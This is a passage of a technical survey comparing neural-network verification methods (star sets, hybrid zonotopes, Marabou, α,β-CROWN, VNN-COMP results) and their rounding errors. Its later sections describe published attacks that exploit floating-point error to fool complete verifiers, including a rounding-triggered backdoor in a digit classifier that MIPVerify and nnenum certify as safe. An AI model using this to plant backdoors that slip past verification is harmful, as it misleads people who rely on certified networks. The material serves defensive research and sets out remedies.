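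Another option is to delete neurons that have little effect on the next layer. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) do this and add an interval to the next layer's biases to cover the error. They measure a neuron's effect by multiplying the width of its output range by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. On a digit classifier with the largest of three perturbations, the method proved 68.8 per cent of 1,000 images robust, taking 3.6 seconds per image. α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes its bounds, proved 66.7 per cent robust in 0.7 seconds per image. At the smallest perturbation, both methods proved the same share of images robust.

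On a colour-image network, the method cut 62,464 neurons to between 3,300 and 3,800 and computed the output set in about 3 seconds. The paper reports a 90 per cent reduction in each layer, but at the larger perturbation the last hidden layer kept more than half of its neurons. The paper gives no robustness results for this network, so the faster computation may be much less accurate.

A compact encoding can have a loose relaxation. In the running example, relaxing the binary variables allows outputs up to 3, although the smallest convex set containing the true outputs is [0, 2]. A hybrid zonotope is sharp if relaxing its binary variables gives exactly the smallest convex set that contains it, so an LP can compute its exact bounds. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) constructs such a set from a network with two inputs and 20 ReLUs. The relaxed set has 2,047 variables and 1,792 equations, compared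 with 102 variables and 60 equations for the ordinary encoding of the same network.

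## Set propagation compared with constraint solving

With a hybrid zonotope, a mixed-integer solver does the hard part of the analysis. A user who only needs to know whether the network is safe can skip computing the reachable set and give the solver the whole verification problem. Each query encodes the network, the input set and the unsafe set as constraints, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies them all.

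### What a solver does with one query

Reluplex and its faster successor Marabou are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers that combine logical search with a procedure for linear inequalities. They represent each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h, and use a modified version of the simplex algorithm for LPs. The solver first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the requirement that h = max(0, z). It then repairs the pairs that violate this requirement, one at a time. If a pair keeps violating it, the solver treats the ReLU's on and off cases separately.

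In the running example, suppose the solver looks for an output of 1.5 or more. It might start with the input (0, 0), h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0, which satisfies every linear constraint. But z₁ is 0 at this input, so h₁ should also be 0. The solver can fix this mismatch by raising z₁ to 1.5, which moves the input to, say, (1, 0.5). There z₂ is 0.5, so the solver sets h₂ to 0.5 as well. The output is now 2, and the solver has found a counterexample without computing any set.

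A mixed-integer solver works on a fixed list of constraints. For an unstable neuron with input between l and u, the usual encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These inequalities force h = z if δ = 1 and h = 0 if δ = 0. The solver branches on the δ's and solves an LP for each case, as it does with the binary variables of a hybrid zonotope.

Branch-and-bound verifiers follow the same plan but replace the LP with a faster way to compute bounds. α,β-CROWN passes linear lower and upper bounds through the network and adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent, processing many cases at once on a GPU. If the bounds do not settle a case, it splits the case at a neuron or along an input. NeuralSAT adds clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron on/off states is impossible, it records the combination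 and skips every later case that contains it.

### Work, memory, reuse and results

| | Stars, all stored | Stars, depth-first | Solver or branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for one query | every piece | every piece, or up to the first violation | the cases that bounds leave open |
| Memory | every star | at most one waiting star per split on the current path | the constraints and the open cases |
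| Second property, same inputs | a check of each stored star | a new run | a new run |
| Result | the reachable set and all unsafe inputs | a verdict and one counterexample | a verdict and one counterexample |

The number of pieces depends only on the network and the input set. Pure enumeration of a safe network therefore takes about as long for an easy property as for a hard one, while a solver's running time also depends on where the unsafe set lies.

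Solvers usually use less memory than storing a reachable set does, but they can also run out. Bak and colleagues mention an earlier test of several tools on property 2 and ACAS Xu network 4,2, where every tool either took more than 55 minutes or ran out of memory. Their depth-first enumeration finished that case in 11 minutes on one thread.

A solver could also recover the complete unsafe input set through repeated queries. After each counterexample, the user would compute the linear region that contains it, forbid that region's activation pattern and run the solver again. For the made-up rule on network 2,8, where 60 of the 421 stars contained violations, this would take 61 queries, including a final one to show that no violations remain. For network 1,6 and property 2, where StarV found 80,621 unsafe pieces, it would take more than 80,000 queries.

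### Stars against Reluplex in 2019

In the first direct comparison, Tran and colleagues ran exact stars and Reluplex on 17 safe ACAS Xu cases and report that stars were on average 18.9 times as fast. However, the star method ran on 90 cores and Reluplex does not use parallel computing, so the speedup is not clear evidence that set propagation is the faster method.

They give a single-core time for only one of the cases, network 2,8 with the property they number 3.

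| Method | Cores | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 1 | 790 s |
| Reluplex | 1 | 653 s |
| Stars | 10 | 80 s |
| Stars | 90 | 31 s |

On equal terms, Reluplex was about 20 per cent faster in this case. If the 90 cores also sped up the other 16 cases by a factor of 25, the average speedup of 18.9 over Reluplex would fall to about 0.74 on a single core, making stars somewhat slower than Reluplex.

The average also gives every case equal weight. Reluplex took 15,194 seconds in total on the 17 cases and the star method took 1,970, a ratio of 7.7. The star method spent most of that time on the one case of property 1, where it was only four times as fast as Reluplex.

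Parallelism is still an advantage of the star method, because with ten cores on an ordinary machine it runs eight times as fast as Reluplex on network 2,8. But the choice of safe cases probably favored the star method. On an unsafe network, Reluplex can stop at the first violation, while this version of the star method builds the whole reachable set before checking for violations.

### When a stored set repays its cost

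Once the reachable set exists, checking another property on the same inputs takes little time. Building the set took on average 95 per cent of the total in the 2019 tests. Applied to network 2,8 on one core, this gives about 750 seconds for building the set and 40 seconds for each check. For n properties, the two methods take

stars: 750 + 40n seconds
Reluplex: 653n seconds.

For one property, Reluplex is faster by 137 seconds. For two, the star-set method takes 830 seconds and Reluplex takes 1,306, so reusing the reachable set has already saved more time than computing it took. For ten, the star-set method takes 1,150 seconds and Reluplex takes 6,530.

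The calculation is less favourable against a faster solver. Suppose the solver answers one query k times as fast as the star method. The stars are ahead once

n > 0.95k/(1 − 0.05k).

| Solver's speed relative to stars (k) | Properties needed before stars are ahead |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 or more | never |

At k = 20, checking the stored stars takes as long as a full solver run, so reusing them saves no time. The formula assumes that all queries take equally long and that the 95 per cent figure, an average over runs on 90 cores, also holds on a single core.

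Few benchmarks offer this kind of reuse, although ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2 do. Reuse is more valuable when a requirement is not yet settled. For example, an engineer who needs the exact maximum of an output can compute it from the stored stars with one LP per star, but would have to test one threshold after another with a solver that returns only "safe" or "unsafe".

### Five tools in 2020

Bak and colleagues compared nnenum's exact mode with four other programs on a six-core laptop. NNV was the original star implementation, Neurify refines interval-based bounds, and ERAN combines zonotopes with a mixed-integer solver. The fourth program, Marabou, ran with 12 parallel workers, and nnenum used 12 threads. With a ten-minute limit per case, four of the programs solved the following numbers of cases on properties 1 to 4.

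| Property | nnenum | Neurify | Marabou | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 38 | 24 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 32 | 45 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| Total (of 180) | 180 | 173 | 112 | 90 |

All seven cases that Neurify missed belong to property 2. Five of them are violations, and nnenum found four of these in about two seconds or less. The other two are networks 3,3 and 4,2, which nnenum proved safe in 83 and 125 seconds.

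The remaining properties apply to one network each, and property 6 has two parts. Times are in seconds.

| Property | Result | nnenum | ERAN | Neurify | NNV | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | safe | 13 | – | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first part | safe | 67 | – | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second part | safe | 76 | – | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | unsafe | 5,948 | – | 804 | – | – |
| 8 | unsafe | 0.7 | – | 64 | – | – |
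| 9 | safe | 88 | 318 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | safe | 12 | – | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

No method is fastest on every property. Properties 7 and 8 are false, so their times depend heavily on how soon each search happens to reach a violation. ERAN supported only property 9, for which its developers had preset a split of the input set into 6,300 parts. Its time of 318 seconds excludes the time they spent finding that number.

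On property 9, whether enumerating paths or refining bounds is faster depends on the implementation. NNV and nnenum both enumerated the same 338,600 paths, but nnenum was 143 times as fast. Neurify, which refines bounds, was 32 times as fast as NNV, but nnenum was more than four times as fast as Neurify.

Marabou took 173 times as long as nnenum on property 9, but only 1.2 times as long as NNV, so the table doesn't show that constraint solving is the worse method. Similar optimisation might have helped Marabou or Neurify just as much. The programs also differed in smaller ways. Starting Python alone took nnenum about 0.6 seconds, by which time Neurify, written in C++, had solved 80 cases. But nnenum used a free LP solver, while some of the others used Gurobi, which is probably faster.

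### Why a distant unsafe set favours bounds

Neurify's clearest win over nnenum was on property 1, where it was faster on all 45 networks and took 281 seconds in total, compared with 4,695 for nnenum. The property's limit of 1,500 is so far above the true scores that, on network 1,1, an upper bound a thousand times the largest score would still prove the property. Neurify therefore rarely has to refine its bounds much.

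A rough calculation shows how the margin matters. Suppose a program divides the input box into smaller boxes of width w, and the error of its bounds on each one is about cw for some constant c. If the true outputs stay a distance m away from the unsafe set, the proof succeeds once cw is at most m. Halving the margin then means halving the width. With five inputs, this can multiply the number of boxes by 2⁵ = 32. (The real increase is usually smaller, because only the boxes whose outputs come close to the unsafe set need dividing.)

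The number of linear regions doesn't depend on m. As the margin shrinks, enumerating the regions eventually takes less time than refining the bounds, provided there are few enough regions to enumerate. This fits the results that exclude property 1, where nnenum was generally faster than Neurify on cases that took more than about two seconds.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP now gives a broader and more current comparison. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points.

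In 2025, α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,567 of 1,600 points, and NeuralSAT came second with 1,430. The star-set tools NNV and nnenum came fifth and sixth of seven, with 796 and 740 points. However, nnenum solved every case in three benchmarks: convolutional networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, a four-input controller for taxiing aircraft, and ACAS Xu. It did much worse on networks for computer systems (11 points) and on logical formulas encoded as networks (44 points).

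NNV's lead over nnenum depends on one doubtful result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 190 proofs by NNV among the 200 cases of an image benchmark, but α,β-CROWN found violations in 29 of the same 200, so the two tools must disagree on at least 19 cases. When the organisers rescored the results and accepted counterexamples that missed the unsafe set by up to a millionth, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. NNV lost 99 points and fell behind nnenum. NNV's probabilistic mode, which does not produce proofs, may have caused these errors.

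The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 points, just ahead of a newcomer, Vibecheck, with 2,279. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came next. NNV was fifth with 1,150, its Python successor n2v eighth with 985, and nnenum eleventh with 489. The table gives the number of cases solved on some of the benchmarks, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark, 2026 | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NNV | n2v | nnenum |
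|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 177 | 118 | 183 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Small image classifiers (cora) | 180 | 152 | 152 | 104 | 145 | 22 |
| Larger image classifiers (cifar100) | 200 | 160 | 158 | 105 | 32 | – |

nnenum's low rank makes its set computations look weaker than they are. On ACAS Xu it proved all 139 safe cases, and the three cases it missed were violations. On the small image classifiers it proved 21 cases safe, compared with 25 for α,β-CROWN, but found only one violation, compared with 127. n2v proved slightly fewer cases than nnenum there and found 126 violations, probably because it starts with a standard gradient-based attack. nnenum also entered only 13 benchmarks and lost points for 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.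 Each of these cancels fifteen correct answers.

Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers did the year before, that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Linear bounds alone are not enough, even for the small ACAS Xu networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs an attack, then tries CROWN's linear bounds and α-CROWN's tighter ones, but never splits the problem into subproblems. It proved 54 of the 139 safe ACAS Xu cases, so the other 85 needed splitting or tighter bounds.

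### How the two approaches converge

A branch-and-bound program consists of a way to describe a case, a bound that may settle it, and a rule for splitting it. In nnenum's mixed mode, each case is a star on the waiting list, the bound is an over-approximation of the remaining layers, and the rule is to split at the next unstable neuron. Each split adds an inequality to the star, and these inequalities record the same on/off choices that α,β-CROWN stores for a case when it splits at neurons.

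The main remaining difference is the order of the splits. nnenum takes the neurons layer by layer, because a neuron's input is an exact linear function of the network's inputs only after the program has settled all the earlier neurons. A general branch-and-bound program can start with whichever neuron causes the most error, in any layer, and may therefore need fewer splits. But if it splits at a neuron in the fifth layer while earlier ones are still unstable, it can describe the resulting case only through approximate constraints, whereas a star is an exact description.

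Each kind of tool now uses techniques from the other. nnenum can use linear bounds like those of CROWN. In 2025, α,β-CROWN gained a step called Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away parts of a case that the bounds have already proved safe and then tightens the bounds on the rest. This resembles the way nnenum shrinks a zonotope's box after each cut. Its developers report that Clip-and-Verify more than halved both the problem size and the running time in proofs of controller stability. CORA and PyRAT are set-based tools that propagate zonotopes, but they also split inputs and neurons and run on graphics processors.

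Vibecheck goes furthest in combining set propagation with constraint solving. Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University, where nnenum also comes from, wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It includes star sets, zonotopes, linear bounds with adjustable slopes, a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a graphics processor. If AI tools let people build competitive verifiers this quickly, future comparisons may depend less on how much programming effort each method has received.

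To decide whether a single property holds, choosing between set propagation and constraint solving now mostly means choosing bounds, a splitting order and hardware. But a program that must return the exact reachable set cannot drop a piece just because a bound shows it is safe, so it must keep splitting until no unstable neurons remain.

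## Rounding error in exact methods

The proofs that star sets and similar representations are exact assume real-number arithmetic, but the programs use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Bak and colleagues state that nnenum ignores rounding errors, mostly because they had no LP solver that was both fast and able to round in a safe direction. They add that NNV, Reluplex, Marabou and ERAN also rely on numerical LP solvers.

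A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, so each operation can introduce a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Single precision, which is common in deployed networks, has 24 binary digits and an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Errors can become much larger when big numbers cancel. For example, evaluating 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right in double precision gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. Doing the subtraction first gives 2020.

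### Where the errors enter

Rounding errors in a star's centre and basis matrix carry over from each layer to the next and slightly shift the cuts, because each cut comes from a row of the matrix. A shifted cut does little harm by itself with ReLU. Both halves use the same boundary, so there is no gap between them, and an input on the wrong side has a neuron value close to zero, where treating the neuron as on or off gives nearly the same result. A shifted cut does more harm with the sign function, because its output jumps at zero.

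LP solvers add a second source of error. They accept a point that violates a constraint by less than some tolerance, often 10⁻⁶, so they may report that an empty star is nonempty. The extra star adds computation and can cause a false alarm. A more serious error occurs when the solver reports a maximum that is slightly too low or calls a thin star empty, because the program then leaves real inputs out of the analysis.

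If the true maximum of a neuron's input is 0, the solver may return 10⁻¹⁰, and the program will split the star unnecessarily. It can avoid this by treating every maximum below a tolerance as zero, but then it also ignores neurons whose true maximum is positive and below the tolerance.

Vertex methods must determine whether a vertex lies exactly on the cutting hyperplane. With weights 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, the vertex (1, 1, 1) should give zero. In double precision the sum is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, depending on the order of addition, so the program puts the vertex on the positive side. This may only add a small extra region to the result. But if the program classifies several nearby vertices inconsistently, its record of faces may no longer describe any possible polytope, and later cuts can miss edges.

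### A thin piece that disappears

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its first neuron receives z = x − 0.9999999. Four later layers each multiply the neuron's output by 100, so the network computes y = 10⁸ · ReLU(z). The rule forbids outputs of 5 or more.

| Piece | Width | True output | Output with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| off: x from 0 to 0.9999999 | 0.9999999 | 0 | 0 |
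| on: x from 0.9999999 to 1 | 0.0000001 | 0 to 10 | 0 |

The largest value of z is 10⁻⁷, so a program that treats anything below 10⁻⁶ as zero never creates the second piece. It computes an empty unsafe input set and reports "safe", but every x from 0.99999995 to 1, an interval of width 5 × 10⁻⁸, gives a forbidden output.

If the later layers did not amplify the neuron's output, the error would be at most 10⁻⁷ and would matter only if the unsafe set were within that distance of the reachable set. A tolerance is therefore most dangerous when the network greatly amplifies small changes or the property holds by a tiny margin.

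A lost piece can also be large in the input space. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10⁻⁷ and its outgoing weights by 10⁷ leaves the network's function unchanged. If we do this to the first neuron of the running example, its input ranges from −2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The same program treats the neuron as always off, although it is on in half of the square. The computed area of inputs whose output is at least 1.5 falls from 0.5625 to 0.125. If we rescale both neurons, the program reports that the network is safe.

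### The deployed network rounds too

Even a verifier that made no rounding errors would analyse the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes in floating point. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth. No ReLU switched on or off, so the exact outputs would have changed linearly, but the computed outputs fluctuated irregularly.

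Rounding errors also depend on the software and hardware. Jia and Rinard compared five ways to compute a convolution in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs, and found that they usually rounded differently. When a machine adds numbers in parallel, the order of addition can change between runs, and a verdict for one order may not hold for another.

### Attacks on complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard used these differences to contradict MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits and one on small colour images. Their attack had three steps:

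1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth would have made the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed altered image that came closest to a wrong classification.
3. They made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels and kept those that brought the real network closer to a mistake.

They tried 32 images per dataset on each of the five implementations, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an allowed image that the real network misclassified, even though MIPVerify had ruled out any such image.

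| Implementation | Digits (of 32) | Colour images (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, which explains its high counts. The attack needs images chosen to lie almost exactly on the boundary of what MIPVerify can prove, so the counts do not show how often ordinary verdicts are wrong. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection against this attack. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN by designing the network's weights.

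Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed the network, and their attack does not depend on a close call. The central neuron computes

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1),

where ω is at least 2⁵⁴ and B is 1 for inputs up to 0.5 and smaller for larger inputs. When B is 1, C should be 1 as well. The deployed network adds the bias of 1 last and gets this right. But a solver that adds 1 to ω first loses it to rounding and gets 0. MIPVerify missed the neuron's effect in every setting tried, with three different solvers. A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, which brings the typical weight down to about 6 or 2. The attack still worked in at least 92 per cent of cases.

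They then used this neuron as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, which is enough to trigger the backdoor in any image. MIPVerify should have found that all the images were vulnerable, but it reported that 4.38 per cent were, the same as for the original network.

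The attack also works on nnenum, which uses star sets. Zombori and colleagues ran nnenum on 980 images that the backdoored network classified correctly. All 980 cases were unsafe, but nnenum returned "safe" for 180 of them and "unknown" for the other 800 within its one-minute limit. Neurify returned "safe" for all 1,000 of its cases, possibly because of a programming error, and RefinePoly, a mode of ERAN, did so for 33 of 980. Zombori and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary, but the nnenum results show that a star-based tool can return a false "safe".

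An attacker can also exploit rounding in the deployed network. Suppose a neuron C adds ω, 1 and −ω, and the next neuron computes ReLU(1 − C). In real arithmetic, C is 1 and the next neuron always outputs 0. On a machine that adds from left to right, C is 0 and the next neuron outputs 1, which can activate a backdoor. An exact verifier would certify this network as safe, which is true of the real-number function but not of the network as it runs on that machine.

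### Wrong answers in competitions

VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers heavily, but it directly checks only reported counterexamples. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers run each one through the network in ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and use the output it computes. A "safe" answer counts as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if every tool misses the violation.

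Few recorded errors have a clear cause. Brix and colleagues note that in 2024 the Gurobi solver inside Marabou classified some problems as infeasible although counterexamples were expected. The Marabou team had not yet resolved the issue. It involved a constraint solver and networks with non-ReLU operations, so it is little evidence about star sets. The penalties that the star-based tools NNV and nnenum received in 2025 and 2026 may also have causes other than rounding.

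In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested verifiers in 2026 on nine small networks from a competition benchmark that encodes logical formulas. They turned off the attacks that normally search for counterexamples first and allowed five minutes per case. JET is their own solver.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong "safe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
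| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| PyRAT, processor, safe rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT, either | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either | 2 | 0 | 7 |

α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver. A good attack can therefore hide a fault in the proof procedure. PyRAT's errors concern a set-based tool, but Tsao and Talbot tested no star-based one. They blame rounding. However, PyRAT's safe version ran out of time on both cases that its other version got wrong, so the experiment does not rule out an ordinary bug.

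### Remedies and their price

Exact rational arithmetic would remove the verifier's own rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues estimate that it is usually at least ten times as slow as floating point. Reluplex therefore uses floating point and periodically rebuilds its equations to limit the build-up of error, though this is not guaranteed to work. Exact arithmetic also needs longer numbers. In an ACAS Xu network, an entry of the last basis matrix is a sum of products of up to seven weights, so if each weight has 24 binary digits, one product can need 168. The verdict would still apply only to a network that computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard say they know of no deep-learning library that can do this.

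Outward rounding is less demanding. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. It doesn't need an LP solver that rounds this way if it can check the solver's answer afterwards. Suppose it needs an upper bound on wα under the predicate Cα ≤ d, and bⱼ is the largest possible size of αⱼ. For any list of non-negative multipliers λ,

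wα ≤ λd + Σⱼ |wⱼ − (λC)ⱼ| bⱼ.

An ordinary solver supplies suitable multipliers as the solution of the dual LP. If they are slightly wrong, the bound is looser but still valid, provided the program rounds the right-hand side upwards. With w = 0, a negative right-hand side proves that the star is empty. This check takes little more than one matrix-vector product per LP, but the program must also allow for rounding in w, C and d. The check gives up strict completeness, because it can't settle cases where the margin is smaller than the rounding error.

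In the table above, PyRAT's safe version settled one case in nine, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the time the processor spends switching rounding modes. PyTorch does not let programs control rounding on graphics processors. Outward rounding can also cover the deployed network's rounding errors, but only for operations the verifier has modelled, so switching the network to the Winograd algorithm or a less precise number format can invalidate the result.

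The simplest remedy is to add a safety margin by proving the property for a slightly larger input set or unsafe set than necessary. This helps with accidental errors in ordinary networks but gives no guarantee. In the thin-piece example, the computed output is wrong by as much as 10, so a margin of 0.001 would not help.

Zombori and colleagues propose defending against their own attack by randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its size. This did not affect the digit classifier's accuracy, but it disrupted the exact cancellation of ω. In about half of the altered networks, the backdoor never switched on. In one where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3 per cent of the test images. Other numerical attacks may still work against this defence.

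A more thorough option is to change the network so that rounding can't affect its results. If all weights and neuron values are multiples of fixed steps, and the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the machine can round each result back to the correct multiple. The verifier and the deployed network then agree exactly. However, the user has to train and verify a different kind of network, for which fewer methods exist.

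Running a counterexample on the deployed network takes little computation and confirms an "unsafe" answer for that machine. No single input can confirm a "safe" answer, but a stored reachable set allows a partial check, because its pieces should cover the whole input set. The user can draw random inputs, check that each belongs to some piece, and compare the piece's formula with the network's output. This would quickly detect the rescaled neuron in the running example, but random inputs would almost never fall in the piece of width 10⁻⁷.
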